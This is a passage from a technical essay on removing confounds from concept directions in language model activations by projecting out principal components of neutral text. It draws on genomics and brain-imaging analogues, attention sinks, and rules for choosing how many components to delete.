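Jacob and colleagues tested almost exactly this version in their simulation, using the 9,900 genes that weren't true controls. The error was 0.28 both when the unwanted variation was nearly unrelated to the factor of interest and when the two were completely confounded. Naive RUV-2 with true controls had an error of 0.67 in the confounded case, about the same as no correction. They explain this failure with an experiment in which all the treated samples are run on Day 1 and all the untreated ones on Day 2. Removing the difference between the days also removes the treatment effect.

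Neutral projection doesn't have this weakness, because its axes come from other texts. If every frightened story contained dialogue and no other story did, neutral texts that varied in dialogue but not in fear would still give the dialogue axis on its own. The simulation is a favourable test of this, however, because it draws the wanted and unwanted effects independently for each gene, and two independent directions in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular.

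We could build a pair for a concept direction by writing the same frightening scene twice, once mostly in dialogue and once mostly in description. If the two versions are equally frightening, subtracting their activations removes the fear and leaves the effect of dialogue.

A method based on pairs can only detect what differs within a pair. In a longer 2012 preprint of the same work, the researchers tried to group brain samples by the patient's sex. Each sample had been run on only one of two types of microarray. When the researchers skipped a step that adjusted for array type, the method based on pairs failed completely, while control genes still worked. Pairs and neutral texts could therefore complement each other.

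A surviving confound can also be hard to notice, because it can make results look better. The preprint describes 147 brain tumours of three subtypes, each measured on three platforms. When the researchers clustered all the uncorrected measurements, the error in recovering the subtypes was 2, the worst possible on a scale from 0 to 2. They then kept measurements from a different platform for each subtype, apart from a few replicate samples, and the error fell to 0. The clusters followed the platforms both times, but the second time the platforms matched the subtypes. Similarly, a fear direction that mainly detected sweaty palms could do very well on new stories written from the same prompt.

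*Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* takes the view that control genes need not be ideal if they help remove unwanted variation according to various metrics. The same could be said of neutral corpora, as long as at least one of the metrics would reveal when a direction has captured the confound.

### When the concept and the confound overlap

So far the concept and the confound have been perpendicular. Now let both $s$ and $n$ have length one, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Deleting $n$ leaves

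$$s - (\cos\theta)\,n$$

which has length $\sin\theta$. The signal gets weaker while the noise in the remaining dimensions stays the same, so relative errors grow as $1/\sin\theta$. Uusitalo and Ilmoniemi derived this rule for locating currents in the brain and confirmed it in simulations of a 122-channel device. At 30 degrees the error is about twice as large as it would be without the interference, and they consider locations unreliable below that.

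Suppose dialogue moves activations along (1, 0) and fear moves them along (0.6, 0.8), an angle of 53 degrees. Removing the dialogue axis from the fear direction leaves (0, 0.8). Dialogue then has no effect on the fear score, which is the desired result, and fear still raises the score, though by 0.64 instead of 1.

Steering with the cleaned direction has a side effect. Since

$$(0, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8) - 0.6 \times (1, 0)$$

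adding it to an activation adds one unit of fear and takes away 0.6 units of dialogue. The best direction for steering would be (0.6, 0.8), which adds fear alone. When a concept and a confound overlap, no single direction can both ignore the confound in scoring and leave it unchanged in steering.

How often wanted and spurious concepts overlap in language models is an open question. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) assume in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* that the two occupy perpendicular subspaces. They note that the concepts can do so without being independent in the data. Cows usually appear on grass in photographs, but a network could still represent cows and grass along perpendicular directions. The researchers concede that a trained network may mix wanted and spurious concepts.

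The confounds most likely to accompany fear, such as danger or high stakes, are related to it in meaning, so there is no reason to expect their directions to be random. The assumption would be safe if concepts had random directions, because two random directions in the 4,608-dimensional activation space of Gemma 2 27B have a typical cosine of only about 0.015.

MEG researchers can correct for the distortion because physics tells them what field a given current should produce. As Uusitalo and Ilmoniemi explain, they apply the projection to the predicted field as well as to the measured one, and look for the current that minimises

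$$\|P m - P\,c(x)\|^2, \qquad P = I - UU^\top$$

where $m$ is the measurement and $c(x)$ is the field predicted for a current with parameters $x$. Both sides have lost the same part, so the loss doesn't bias the fit. Nothing comparable predicts what pattern fear should produce in a language model. MNE-CPP also advises checking how much the projection reduces the effect of interest, and this is easy to do for a concept direction.

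A related precaution is to treat both sides of a comparison alike. In *Signal-Space Projection Suppresses the tACS Artifact in EEG Recordings*, Vosskuhl, Mutanen and colleagues (2020) built an artificial head and played a recording of real brain activity through a source inside it while electrical stimulation swamped the sensors. They compared three ways to remove the interference, and only signal-space projection reduced the error to the level of the background noise.

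However, they first apply the same projection to the clean reference recording, so the error doesn't count any signal that both recordings lost. They recommend this for comparing two datasets, and it would have mattered in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, which compared cleaned emotion directions with a raw sentiment direction. But this error can't measure how much of the concept the projection removed.

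### Global signal regression

Brain imaging researchers had a long dispute over a closely related step. Functional MRI tracks blood flow at thousands of points in the brain. Breathing and head movements affect nearly all of them, so many researchers average the signal over the whole brain and regress this global signal out of every point. But Schölvinck and colleagues found in 2010, in monkeys, that electrical activity at a single site in the cortex rose and fell with the MRI signal across most of it. Removing the global signal therefore removes some brain activity too, just as removing a neutral component might remove some pleasantness.

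The main dispute was about negative correlations. After the regression, some brain networks appeared to be active when others were quiet. Murphy and colleagues showed in 2009 that the regression makes negative correlations inevitable. The cleaned signals $x_1, \dots, x_N$ add up to zero at every moment, so for any point $j$,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \operatorname{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = -\operatorname{Var}(x_j)$$

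and some of these covariances must be negative. Fox and colleagues replied in the same year that the arithmetic doesn't determine which regions end up opposed, and that the observed pattern had features it couldn't explain. In 2017 Murphy and Fox wrote a joint review, which concluded that there is no single right way to process the data.

Subtracting the mean over all the emotions imposes a constraint like this, but neutral projection doesn't, because its axes come from separate texts. After the subtraction, the directions add up to zero, and they still do after the projection, because it is linear. If these $N$ directions have equal length, the average cosine between different ones must be $-1/(N-1)$, which is only −0.006 for 171 emotions but −0.14 for the eight in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* A negative cosine between joy and sadness therefore means that they differ in opposite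 ways from the average emotion in the set. With a different set of emotions, the same two could have a positive cosine.

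## What do the largest neutral components contain?

Researchers who use neutral projection usually assume it removes surface properties of text. *Gemotions*, an online replication of the emotion study on Google's Gemma 4 31B, lists syntax, topic and style. Hollowell suggests token frequency, length and formatting, but did not measure what the components contain. These guesses are plausible, but activations also have a few very large entries on almost any text, and in some models these could account for most of the neutral variance.

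### Shared offsets and massive activations

Activations from unrelated texts tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Researchers usually measure it as the average cosine similarity between such activations. In 2019, Ethayarajh found an average of about 0.99 in the last layer of GPT-2.

Activations have high cosine similarity partly because they all share a mean vector. If the analysis subtracts this mean, it does not affect the neutral components. But some large entries also vary between texts. Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that one to three of the 768 entries can dominate cosine similarity in models such as GPT-2 and BERT. If one of these outlier dimensions varies a lot between texts, the first component will point almost exactly along it. The same study found that these entries are often not the ones that matter most for the model's predictions.

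In 2024 Sun, Chen and colleagues described a more extreme case, which they called massive activations. On a few tokens, single entries are up to 100,000 times as large as a typical entry. In Meta's Llama 2 7B, they occur on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the text. Setting them to zero ruined the model's predictions, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference, so they work like constants built into the model.

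Later work traced massive activations largely to attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. Each attention head gives the tokens it can draw on weights that add up to one. When a head has nothing useful to add, most of its weight goes to a token that barely affects the result, usually the first. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to a billion parameters in which the weights didn't have to add up to one, and no sinks appeared. Qiu and colleagues (2025) let each head scale down its own output, which cut the first token's share of attention from about 47% to 5% and also shrank the massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that sinks and massive activations can each occur without the other when a model normalises its activations at a different point.

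For principal component analysis, the important fact is how long the activations of these tokens are. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), beginning-of-sequence tokens and attention sinks had activations ten to a hundred times as long as those of ordinary tokens. Suppose ordinary activations have length 1, and a share $p$ of all tokens have activations of length $M$ along one fixed axis. The variance along that axis is then roughly

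$$p(1-p)M^2$$

If texts are 500 tokens long and only the first token is a sink, $p$ is 1/500. With $M = 100$, the variance is about 20, while all the ordinary tokens together contribute at most about 1. One token in 500 would then produce a component that explains about 95% of the variance. With $M = 10$, it would explain at least about 17%. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result and observed the effect in models with between 410 million and 120 billion parameters.

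### A single axis in two Qwen models

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* found that a single component explained over 99% of the neutral variance in both Qwen2.5 models. The study computed the components from 12,810 neutral Reddit comments, at layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 18 of the larger.

The participation ratio shows how concentrated this is. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026) uses it to count how many equally strong directions a given spread of variance corresponds to:

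$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio would be 10 if the variance were spread evenly over ten directions, but it is about 1.005 and 1.018 for the two Qwen models. The cleaning therefore deleted a single axis in each model, not several axes for topic and style. Any threshold up to 99% would have deleted the same axis.

The study doesn't identify what this axis represents. A likely candidate is the length of the comment, which can enter through the first token. Qwen2.5 adds no special token at the start of a text, so the first word of each comment probably becomes the attention sink. The study then averages over all the ordinary tokens in a comment, including that first word. If the first token has activation $g$ and the comment has $n$ tokens, the average is

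$$\bar a = \frac{g}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=2}^{n} a_t$$

Since $g$ is nearly the same for every comment, the position of $\bar a$ along $g$ depends mainly on $1/n$. Suppose $g$ is 100 times as long as an ordinary activation, and half the comments have 10 tokens while the other half have 25. The averages then lie at about 10 and 4 along $g$, so their variance is about 9. If the other tokens vary independently with a total variance of 1, averaging reduces that variance to less than 0.1. The axis along $g$ would then explain about 99% of the variance in the averages, which is close to what the study found.

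This would also explain how the axis got into the emotion directions. If grateful comments are shorter than angry ones, as "Thanks!" suggests, their average contains more of $g$, so the raw gratitude direction would partly measure brevity.

Another result from the study supports this explanation. The raw directions appear to lie mostly along the top component, because deleting it sharply raised their cosine with the sentiment direction. The researchers also removed the whole space spanned by the raw directions from the activations of individual tokens. This time the texts followed a prompt, so none of these tokens was the first. The removal took away only 4.66% of the tokens' squared length in the smaller model and 8.10% in the larger. It would have taken away much more if ordinary tokens had large values along the top component. The component that dominates the averages is therefore fairly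 weak on ordinary tokens, as we would expect if its variance came from the first token.

A simple, direct test would be to leave the first token out of each average and recompute the components, or to check how strongly the top component correlates with $1/n$. Sofroniew and colleagues average from the 50th token onwards, which already skips the first token. The Reddit comments are too short for this, because GoEmotions contains only comments of 3 to 30 words, counting punctuation marks as words. If length is the explanation, dropping one token from each comment could have had most of the projection's effect, and we could infer little from the 99% figure about models and corpora where the average starts later.

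### Model size and cosine comparisons

Anisotropy varies between models. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extracted vectors for 21 emotions from twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The rank correlation between anisotropy and size was −0.88, so larger models tended to be less anisotropic. But the twelve are base and instruction-tuned versions of six models, mostly from different families, so the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences in design and training.

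Gemma 3 1B had the highest anisotropy, at 0.997 for the base model and 0.982 after instruction tuning. For each model, Jeong computed a table of the cosines between all pairs of emotions and correlated the tables across models. Tables from the other five families correlated with each other at 0.74 to 0.92, but the table from the base version of Gemma 3 1B correlated with every other model's at only about 0.20. Jeong concludes that comparisons based on cosines are unreliable when anisotropy exceeds 0.95.

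A shared offset would squeeze the cosines together. If it makes up a share $s$ of the squared length of two equally long vectors, and the rest of each vector ($x$ and $y$) is perpendicular to it, then

$$\cos(a, b) = s + (1-s)\cos(x, y)$$

With $s = 0.997$, every cosine lies between 0.994 and 1. This narrow range doesn't change the order of the cosines, so it can't lower a rank correlation. For the same reason, as Jeong notes, a linear rescaling of the table can't repair the comparison. Jeong had also subtracted the mean over the emotions before computing the cosines.

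A dominant axis of variation would be a better explanation than a constant offset. Two emotions on the same side of the axis would have a cosine near 1, and two on opposite sides a cosine near −1, almost regardless of what else the vectors contained. If neutral text varied along the same axis, neutral projection could remove it. Jeong's pipeline didn't include this step, so we can't tell from the data whether it would have helped. Gemma 3 1B may also simply represent emotions differently.

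### Topic, position and length

There is better evidence that topic and position account for large axes in activations generally. Song and Zhong (2023) split the activation at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$a_{c,t} = \mu + p_t + b_c + r_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $p_t$ is the average effect of the position, $b_c$ is the average effect of the text, and $r_{c,t}$ is the remainder. In several models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, the position effects formed a smooth curve in a few dimensions, the text effects clustered by topic, and the two kinds of effect were nearly perpendicular to each other.

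If we average $p_t$ over a text from token 50 to token $n$, the result depends only on $n$. A long dialogue and a short one therefore have different averages even if they are otherwise alike. So components computed from whole dialogues could reflect both topic and length, as Hollowell and *Gemotions* suggest.

Hollowell also computed neutral components from the embedding table, by averaging the fixed vectors of the tokens in each dialogue. This average depends only on which tokens occur and how often, so these components can reflect vocabulary, including words typical of a topic and formatting symbols, but not word order or context. Components from the later layers that researchers use for emotion directions can also reflect word order and context.

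### How to label a component

The simplest way to label a component is to read the texts at its two ends. For component $u_i$ and a text with average activation $a_j$, the coordinate is

$$z_{ij} = u_i \cdot (a_j - \bar a)$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean over the corpus. If the 20 texts with the highest coordinates all contain code and the 20 lowest are all about cooking, the component probably has something to do with programming. Both ends matter because the sign of a component is arbitrary. It's also easy to find a theme in any 20 texts, so a good check is whether someone who knows only the proposed label can predict which end new texts will fall on.

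Regression on measured properties of the texts is more systematic:

$$z_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{length}_j) + \beta_2\,\text{code}_j + \beta_3\,\text{pleasantness}_j + \dots$$

$R^2$, the share of the variance in $z$ that these properties explain, measures how much of the component they account for. Including a pleasantness rating among the properties also tests whether the component contains part of an emotion the researcher wants to keep.

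A regression on topic can explain much of a component by chance because there are many topics. With $G$ topics and $N$ texts, random labels give an expected $R^2$ of $(G-1)/(N-1)$. Hollowell has five neutral dialogues for each of 100 topics, so random labels would explain about 20% of a component's variance. *Gemotions* has twelve dialogues per topic, which lowers this to about 8%.

Another method, vocabulary readout, multiplies the component by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest and lowest scores serve as a label. For Sofroniew and colleagues' "desperate" direction, the top tokens included "urgent" and "bankrupt". The method works less well at early layers. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell ranked all 256,000 tokens by their scores on each emotion direction. The median rank of the emotion's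 own word was about 23,700 at layer 22 and about 5,400 at layer 23. A component from an early layer could therefore have a clear meaning even if its list of tokens is unreadable.

Hollowell also tried applying the model's final normalisation before the readout, as the model does with real activations. This made the lists worse, apparently because the normalisation multiplies some entries by up to 82, which amplifies directions unrelated to the emotion. Neutral components are also directions along which activations differ, not complete activations, so the plain product, without normalisation, is probably better for them too.

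Labels for single components can also be unstable. If two components, such as topic and length, have almost the same variance, a slightly different sample can swap or mix them. If both are deleted, this changes their labels but not the cleaned direction, because the projection depends only on the space that the deleted components span together. Recomputing the components on redrawn samples of neutral texts shows which labels are stable.

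### How data choices change the axes

The same texts can give very different components depending on whether each data point is a single token or the average over a text. Suppose an axis separating punctuation from words has a variance of 50 within texts and 0.1 between them, while a topic axis has a variance of 1 within texts and 2 between them. Over single tokens, the punctuation axis comes first, with a total variance of 50.1 compared with 3 for topic. Averaging over 200 independent tokens divides the variance within texts by 200, so the topic axis comes first, with a variance of about 2 compared with 0.35 for punctuation.

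Components computed from averages may therefore remove little of the noise in single-token scores. This could be one reason why at least 52% of the cleaned emotion vectors in Hollowell's replication peaked on tokens that have a structural role and no concept of their own.

Leaving out the centring step can change the result just as much. Without centring, the decomposition finds the main axes of

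$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j a_j a_j^\top = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$$

instead of those of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This is why the first axis then points roughly along the mean $\mu$ when $\mu$ is long. In the earlier toy model, where cleaning turned the fear direction (3, 2) into (0, 2), the neutral passages have a mean of (4, 1). Without centring, the first axis is about (0.98, 0.20), and deletion leaves about (−0.27, 1.34). The fear score would now fall as dialogue increases.

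*Gemotions* describes its procedure as a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the neutral activations, which gives principal components only if the activations are centred first. In a highly anisotropic model, the mean could account for more than half of the uncentred total. A 50% threshold would then delete only the mean direction and leave topic and style mostly in place. Subtracting the mean over emotions has already removed the shared offset from the emotion directions, so this deletion might change them very little.

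The number of texts also limits the number of components, because $n$ data points have at most $n - 1$ principal components. Even below that limit, the number needed to explain a given share of the variance can grow with the sample. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* reports that, in one set of synthetic dialogues, explaining 90% of the variance took 34 components for 51 dialogues and 139 for 401. These were embeddings of whole conversations, not residual stream activations, but the same limit applies. With a small neutral set, the components partly describe the particular texts in it.

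### The neutral sets in published studies

Researchers who follow the same recipe have used very different neutral sets. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) used 200 factual question-and-answer dialogues with Llama 3.1 8B. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracted six emotions from models that process both text and images. It used a separate neutral set for each of three story collections and four image collections, so the neutral components for photographs of faces come from neutral faces.

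| Study | Neutral set | Maximum number of components | Vectors projected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Dialogues, number not given | Unknown | Centred |
| Hollowell | 500 dialogues | 499 | Centred |
| *Gemotions* | 1,200 dialogues | 1,199 | Centred |
| Hong | 200 factual dialogues | 199 | Centred |
| *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* | 12,810 Reddit comments | 896 or 2,048, the models' dimensions | Centred |
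| *Reading Between The Lines* | 250 stories | 249 | Centred |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | 40 stories | 39 | Uncentred |
| Xing and colleagues | 1,200 stories per text source; 3,000 images in three image sources and 281 to 500 in the fourth | 1,199 for stories; up to 2,999 for images | Centred |

"Centred" here means that the researchers subtracted an average over emotions from each emotion's mean before the projection. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* is the exception, but this affects its main results less than one might expect. With $P = I - UU^\top$ for the projection and $\bar u$ for the average of the emotion means $u_e$,

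$$P u_e - P\bar u = P(u_e - \bar u)$$

Subtracting the average after the projection therefore gives the same vectors as subtracting it before. The paper's main analysis is a principal component analysis (PCA) of the 171 emotion vectors, and PCA normally subtracts the average itself. Scores from the uncentred vectors, or plain cosines between them, would still be affected by any part of the shared offset that the projection left in.

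The choice between dialogues and stories depends on what the cleaning is for. Neutral stories are the closer match for removing bias that came from emotional stories, because they vary in setting, characters and style. Dialogues are better for reducing noise in the scores of an AI assistant's replies, because they vary in the same ways as those replies. Sofroniew and colleagues used their directions mostly on dialogues, so their neutral set suits noise reduction. *Reading Between The Lines* used neutral stories to clean directions for scoring legal depositions, which may vary in quite different ways.

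It's hard to tell from these studies how much the neutral set affects the final directions, because the neutral set usually changes along with the emotional texts. Xing and colleagues compared the relationships among the six emotions using a similarity measure that reaches 1 for identical geometry. The median was 0.99 when the models differed but the text source was the same, and 0.90 when the sources differed but the model was the same. But the neutral set changed whenever the source did. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* found that its second axis correlated with human ratings of arousal at up to 0.45 with stories written by Gemma and at most 0.21 with stories written by Apertus, a Swiss open model. Each model also wrote the neutral stories for its own corpus. To isolate the effect of the neutral set, researchers would need to clean the same raw directions with several neutral sets.

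## How is the number of removed components chosen?

A variance threshold $\tau$ becomes a number of deleted components, $k$, through the neutral spectrum, which is the list of variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ along the neutral components. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* states the usual rule, which takes the smallest number of leading components that reaches the threshold:

$$k(\tau) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d} \ge \tau\right\}$$

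The wording of the 50% threshold affects how many components are removed. If the first component explains 90% of the variance, the smallest number of components that reaches 50% is one, but the largest number that stays under 50% is zero.

### The spread of the 50% threshold

Other researchers adopted the 50% threshold of Sofroniew and colleagues within weeks. Hong used it in April 2026, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, *Reading Between The Lines*, Xing and colleagues, Hollowell and *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* later did the same. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong about why positive emotions make models sycophantic, removes components explaining "about 50%" of the variance in 600 neutral stories.

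None of these seven studies mentions trying another threshold when describing the step. Hollowell and *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* compare raw directions with cleaned ones, which amounts to testing only thresholds of 0% and 50%.

Hollowell kept the figure because the study is a replication, and chose not to tune any inherited setting to make Gemma agree with Claude. This makes sense for a setting like the list of 171 emotions, which is the same in any model. It makes less sense for a variance threshold, because the same percentage can remove very different things in two models.

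### One threshold, different deletions

In one spectrum, a single component holds 99.7% of the variance, while another spectrum has 1,000 components, with the variance of component $i$ proportional to $1/i$.

| Threshold | Deleted when one component holds 99.7% | Deleted when variance falls as $1/i$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 24 |
| 70% | 1 | 106 |
| 99% | 1 | 928 |

The choice of threshold makes no difference in the first model, but raising the threshold from 50% to 70% in the second removes another 82 axes.

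In real models, the first component often holds most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the spectra of ten models on Wikipedia text, with one data point per token. In the middle layers, the first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, so a 50% threshold would remove only that component in all ten models.

A few tokens can determine which case applies. At layer 7 of Qwen3 8B, the first component held 99.7% of the variance. When Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of tokens whose activations were more than five times as long as the median, its share fell to 2.9%. Since no later component can hold more variance than the first, reaching 50% would then take at least 18 components instead of one. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out only the first token of each passage cut the first component's share from 96.6% to 2.9%.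 In Qwen2.5 7B, the share stayed at 99.7% after the same omission, so if the smaller Qwen2.5 models behave the same way, dropping the first token wouldn't remove their dominant axis.

The number also changes between layers of the same model. Delisle and Tan list the shares of the first two components at every layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model. From these we can work out $k$ at 50%, or at least a lower bound:

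| Place in Pythia 160M | Share of first component | Components deleted at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 5.0% | At least 12 |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | At least 8 |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 1 |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 1 |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 2 |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | At least 22 |

These figures are for single tokens, while most emotion studies use averages over texts. *The Geometry of Yes* also notes that the number of components varied by layer and model.

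This makes comparisons between layers harder to interpret. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* measured the correlation between the main axis of the emotion vectors and human ratings of pleasantness across the layers of Gemma 4 E4B. With stories written by Apertus, the correlation peaked at 0.79 in the first half of the network and fell to near zero by layer 18. The overall arrangement of the vectors changed only gradually, so a sudden change in the cleaning is probably not the whole explanation. But if $k$ jumped around that layer, the cleaning could have moved pleasantness off the main axis. Plotting $k$ by layer would be an easy check.

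There are at most as many components as neutral texts, and the half with the highest variance always accounts for at least half of the total variance. A 50% threshold therefore removes at most 20 components with the 40 stories in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* and at most 250 with Hollowell's 500 dialogues.

### Neutral variance and the concept

Even within one model, the threshold doesn't tell us how much of a concept direction the projection deletes. The removed fraction is

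$$f_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} (u_i \cdot v)^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

and the variances $\lambda_i$ don't appear in it. They only determine the order of the components and where the sum stops. In the $1/i$ example, a direction lying along the first component would lose everything at a threshold of 50%, and a direction along the 25th would lose nothing. One spread evenly over all 1,000 components would lose 2.4%. Hollowell's 18% is thus a measurement about Gemma 2 27B and these emotion vectors, and someone who uses the same threshold on another model has no reason to expect a similar figure.

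### Rules based on sampling noise

Statisticians have better-founded rules for choosing the number of components than using a round percentage. Three well-known rules compare the spectrum with what noise alone would produce.

The psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965. It generates random data with as many rows and columns as the real data but with uncorrelated columns, then computes the components of the random data. It counts a real component if its variance exceeds the average variance of random components with the same rank. A common variant makes the random data by shuffling each column of the real data separately. The method assumes that noise is independent across columns and aims to exclude components that chance correlations could have produced.

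Massive activations can make the shuffled version unreliable. Shuffling an entry of the activation across texts leaves its variance unchanged, so if one entry accounts for nearly all the variance, the top component of the shuffled data is almost as large as the real one. The rule could then reject the axis that dominates the scores. Horn used correlations, which put every column on the same scale. This avoids the problem but changes the components.

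The second rule uses a formula in place of simulation. For $N$ independent data points with $d$ independent entries, each with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the largest variance that a component of pure noise should have when $N$ and $d$ are large:

$$\lambda_+ = \sigma^2\left(1 + \sqrt{d/N}\right)^2$$

With Hollowell's 500 dialogues and 4,608 dimensions, this edge is about 16 times $\sigma^2$, so the top component of pure noise would look about 16 times as strong as it really is because there are so few texts. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* uses 12,810 comments, and its smaller model has 896 dimensions, so the edge there is only 1.6 times $\sigma^2$.

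The formula fails when the noise is correlated. Suppose 100 entries contain only noise, each with variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The true variance along their shared axis is $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$. With 10,000 data points the edge is 1.21, so the rule would classify this axis as signal. *BM4D-PC* (Campos, Szczupak and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in removing noise from MRI scans. It explains that the way scanners sample and reconstruct images makes the noise in nearby points correlated, which makes the Marchenko-Pastur edge unreliable for choosing $k$. The paper's method avoids the choice by filtering every component and discarding none, on the grounds that all of them contain both signal and noise.

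Activations have correlated entries too, and tokens from the same text are not independent data points. If Hollowell's dialogues had 400 tokens each, treating all 200,000 tokens as independent would put the edge at $1.3\sigma^2$ instead of $16\sigma^2$. The right value for token data is probably between the two.

Gavish and Donoho's rule from 2014 has a more specific aim, which is to reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a noisy copy with the smallest squared error. For an $n \times n$ matrix with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, it keeps the singular values above

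$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{3}}\,\sqrt{n}\,\sigma \approx 2.31\,\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$$

If $\sigma$ is unknown, the cutoff is 2.858 times the median singular value. The cutoff is higher than the largest singular value that noise alone produces, about $2\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$, so the rule also discards some components that are detectably real. Their estimated directions are so noisy that including them would make the reconstruction worse.

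All three rules separate structure from sampling noise, but neutral projection needs a rule that separates confounds from everything else the model represents. Topic, length and small variations in pleasantness are all real structure in neutral text. With enough texts, the three rules would classify them all as real, and the projection would remove them. Collecting more neutral text would tend to make this worse, because more components would be classified as real.

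Noise rules are more useful as an upper limit on $k$. A component that the sample barely determines isn't a reliable estimate of any confound, so there is little reason to delete it. We can also test this without assuming independent noise, by splitting the neutral texts into two halves and computing the top $k$ components of each, $U_A$ and $U_B$. The overlap

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\|U_A^\top U_B\|_F^2$$

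is the average squared length that components from one half keep when we project them onto the space of the other. It is 1 if the two spaces are identical and about $k/d$ if they are unrelated. If it is already low at the $k$ that the 50% threshold selects, the neutral set is too small for that threshold.

### A fixed number

Some researchers set $k$ directly. Mu and Viswanath's rule for word embeddings, about one component per hundred dimensions, would remove 46 components for Gemma 2 27B. Fixing $k$ makes the number of deleted axes explicit, but it assumes that confounds take up a similar number of leading axes in every model. Unless someone has tuned $k$, its value doesn't optimise anything.

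*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) deletes the top $k$ components of the emotional shifts themselves, without using a neutral corpus. The paper treats these components as differences between tasks, but the largest differences among emotional shifts may be emotional. In Hollowell's replication, the main axis of the emotion vectors tracked pleasantness, so deleting the top component of that set would have removed pleasantness.

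A related option is to delete part of a component. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), which steers a speech model with four emotion directions, takes the main axis $u$ that the four share and varies how much of it each direction keeps:

$$v_\beta = v - (1 - \beta)(u \cdot v)\,u$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ leaves the direction unchanged, and $\beta = 0$ removes the component. Values in between are useful when one axis dominates the spectrum, because a variance threshold would either remove that axis entirely or leave it alone.

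### Choosing by performance

The remaining approach is to try several values of $k$ and keep the one that works best on held-out texts. This optimises the quantity we care about, provided that those texts resemble the ones the direction will score. In a neighbouring field, *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which predicts a model's factual errors from its activations, tried thresholds of 85%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and its accuracy measure changed by at most 1 to 2%. That stability doesn't carry over to neutral projection, because the paper keeps the components that reach the threshold, so all four versions include the largest axes, which neutral projection deletes first.

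Delisle and Tan deleted different numbers of leading components in their sweep. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, and checked how many of the 50 most important features reappeared after retraining. In Pythia 160M, 4% reappeared when no components were removed, 86% when one was removed, and between 74% and 90% when 2 to 50 were removed, so nearly all the benefit came from removing the first component. A concept direction in the same model might show the same pattern, but these figures measure the stability of features, so we can't use them to estimate how much of a concept a larger $k$ would destroy.

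*DeGMatch* (2026) has the most useful example of a sweep over $k$, the number of components removed. It compares gradients to select training examples that should improve a language model's reasoning, and deletes the top 50 components of those gradients. It tracks how well the selection works for the target task and how strongly it responds to a matched control that isn't the target. Deleting more components steadily reduced the response to the control. Results on three years of the AIME, a mathematics competition, were fairly stable over a broad range of $k$, and the average was highest at $k = 50$.

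### How tuning can reward a confound

Tuning $k$ on the concept's own texts can select the wrong value even when those texts are new. Take the earlier example in which frightened training stories contained more dialogue, and add a noisy topic axis. There are now three neutral components:

- Topic has a variance of 100, and fear raises activations along it by 1.
- Dialogue has a variance of 4. The frightened stories average 3 higher, but fear itself has no effect.
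- The third component has a variance of 1, and fear raises it by 1.

The raw direction is (1, 3, 1). The table gives the separation $d'$ on new stories from the same source and on balanced texts where dialogue is unrelated to fear.

| Components deleted | $d'$ on the same kind of stories | $d'$ on balanced texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A researcher who tunes the number of components on the first kind of story would remove only one, leaving a direction that detects dialogue. Using the 50% threshold also removes only one, because topic alone explains 95% of the variance in the neutral texts. Only the balanced texts show that the second component should be removed too.

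*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, to compare directions computed from a balanced set of texts with directions from a deliberately skewed set of the same size, in which about 90% of the examples come from one cluster of topics. The steering score of a plain mean-centred direction fell from 0.565 with the balanced set to 0.306 with the skewed one, and the skewed direction's cosine with the topic axis reached 0.849. Removing that one axis, located using topic labels, raised the score to 0.583. Someone testing neutral projection could start from the same skewed direction, raise $k$ step by step, and see whether the score reaches 0.583.

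### Setting up a sweep

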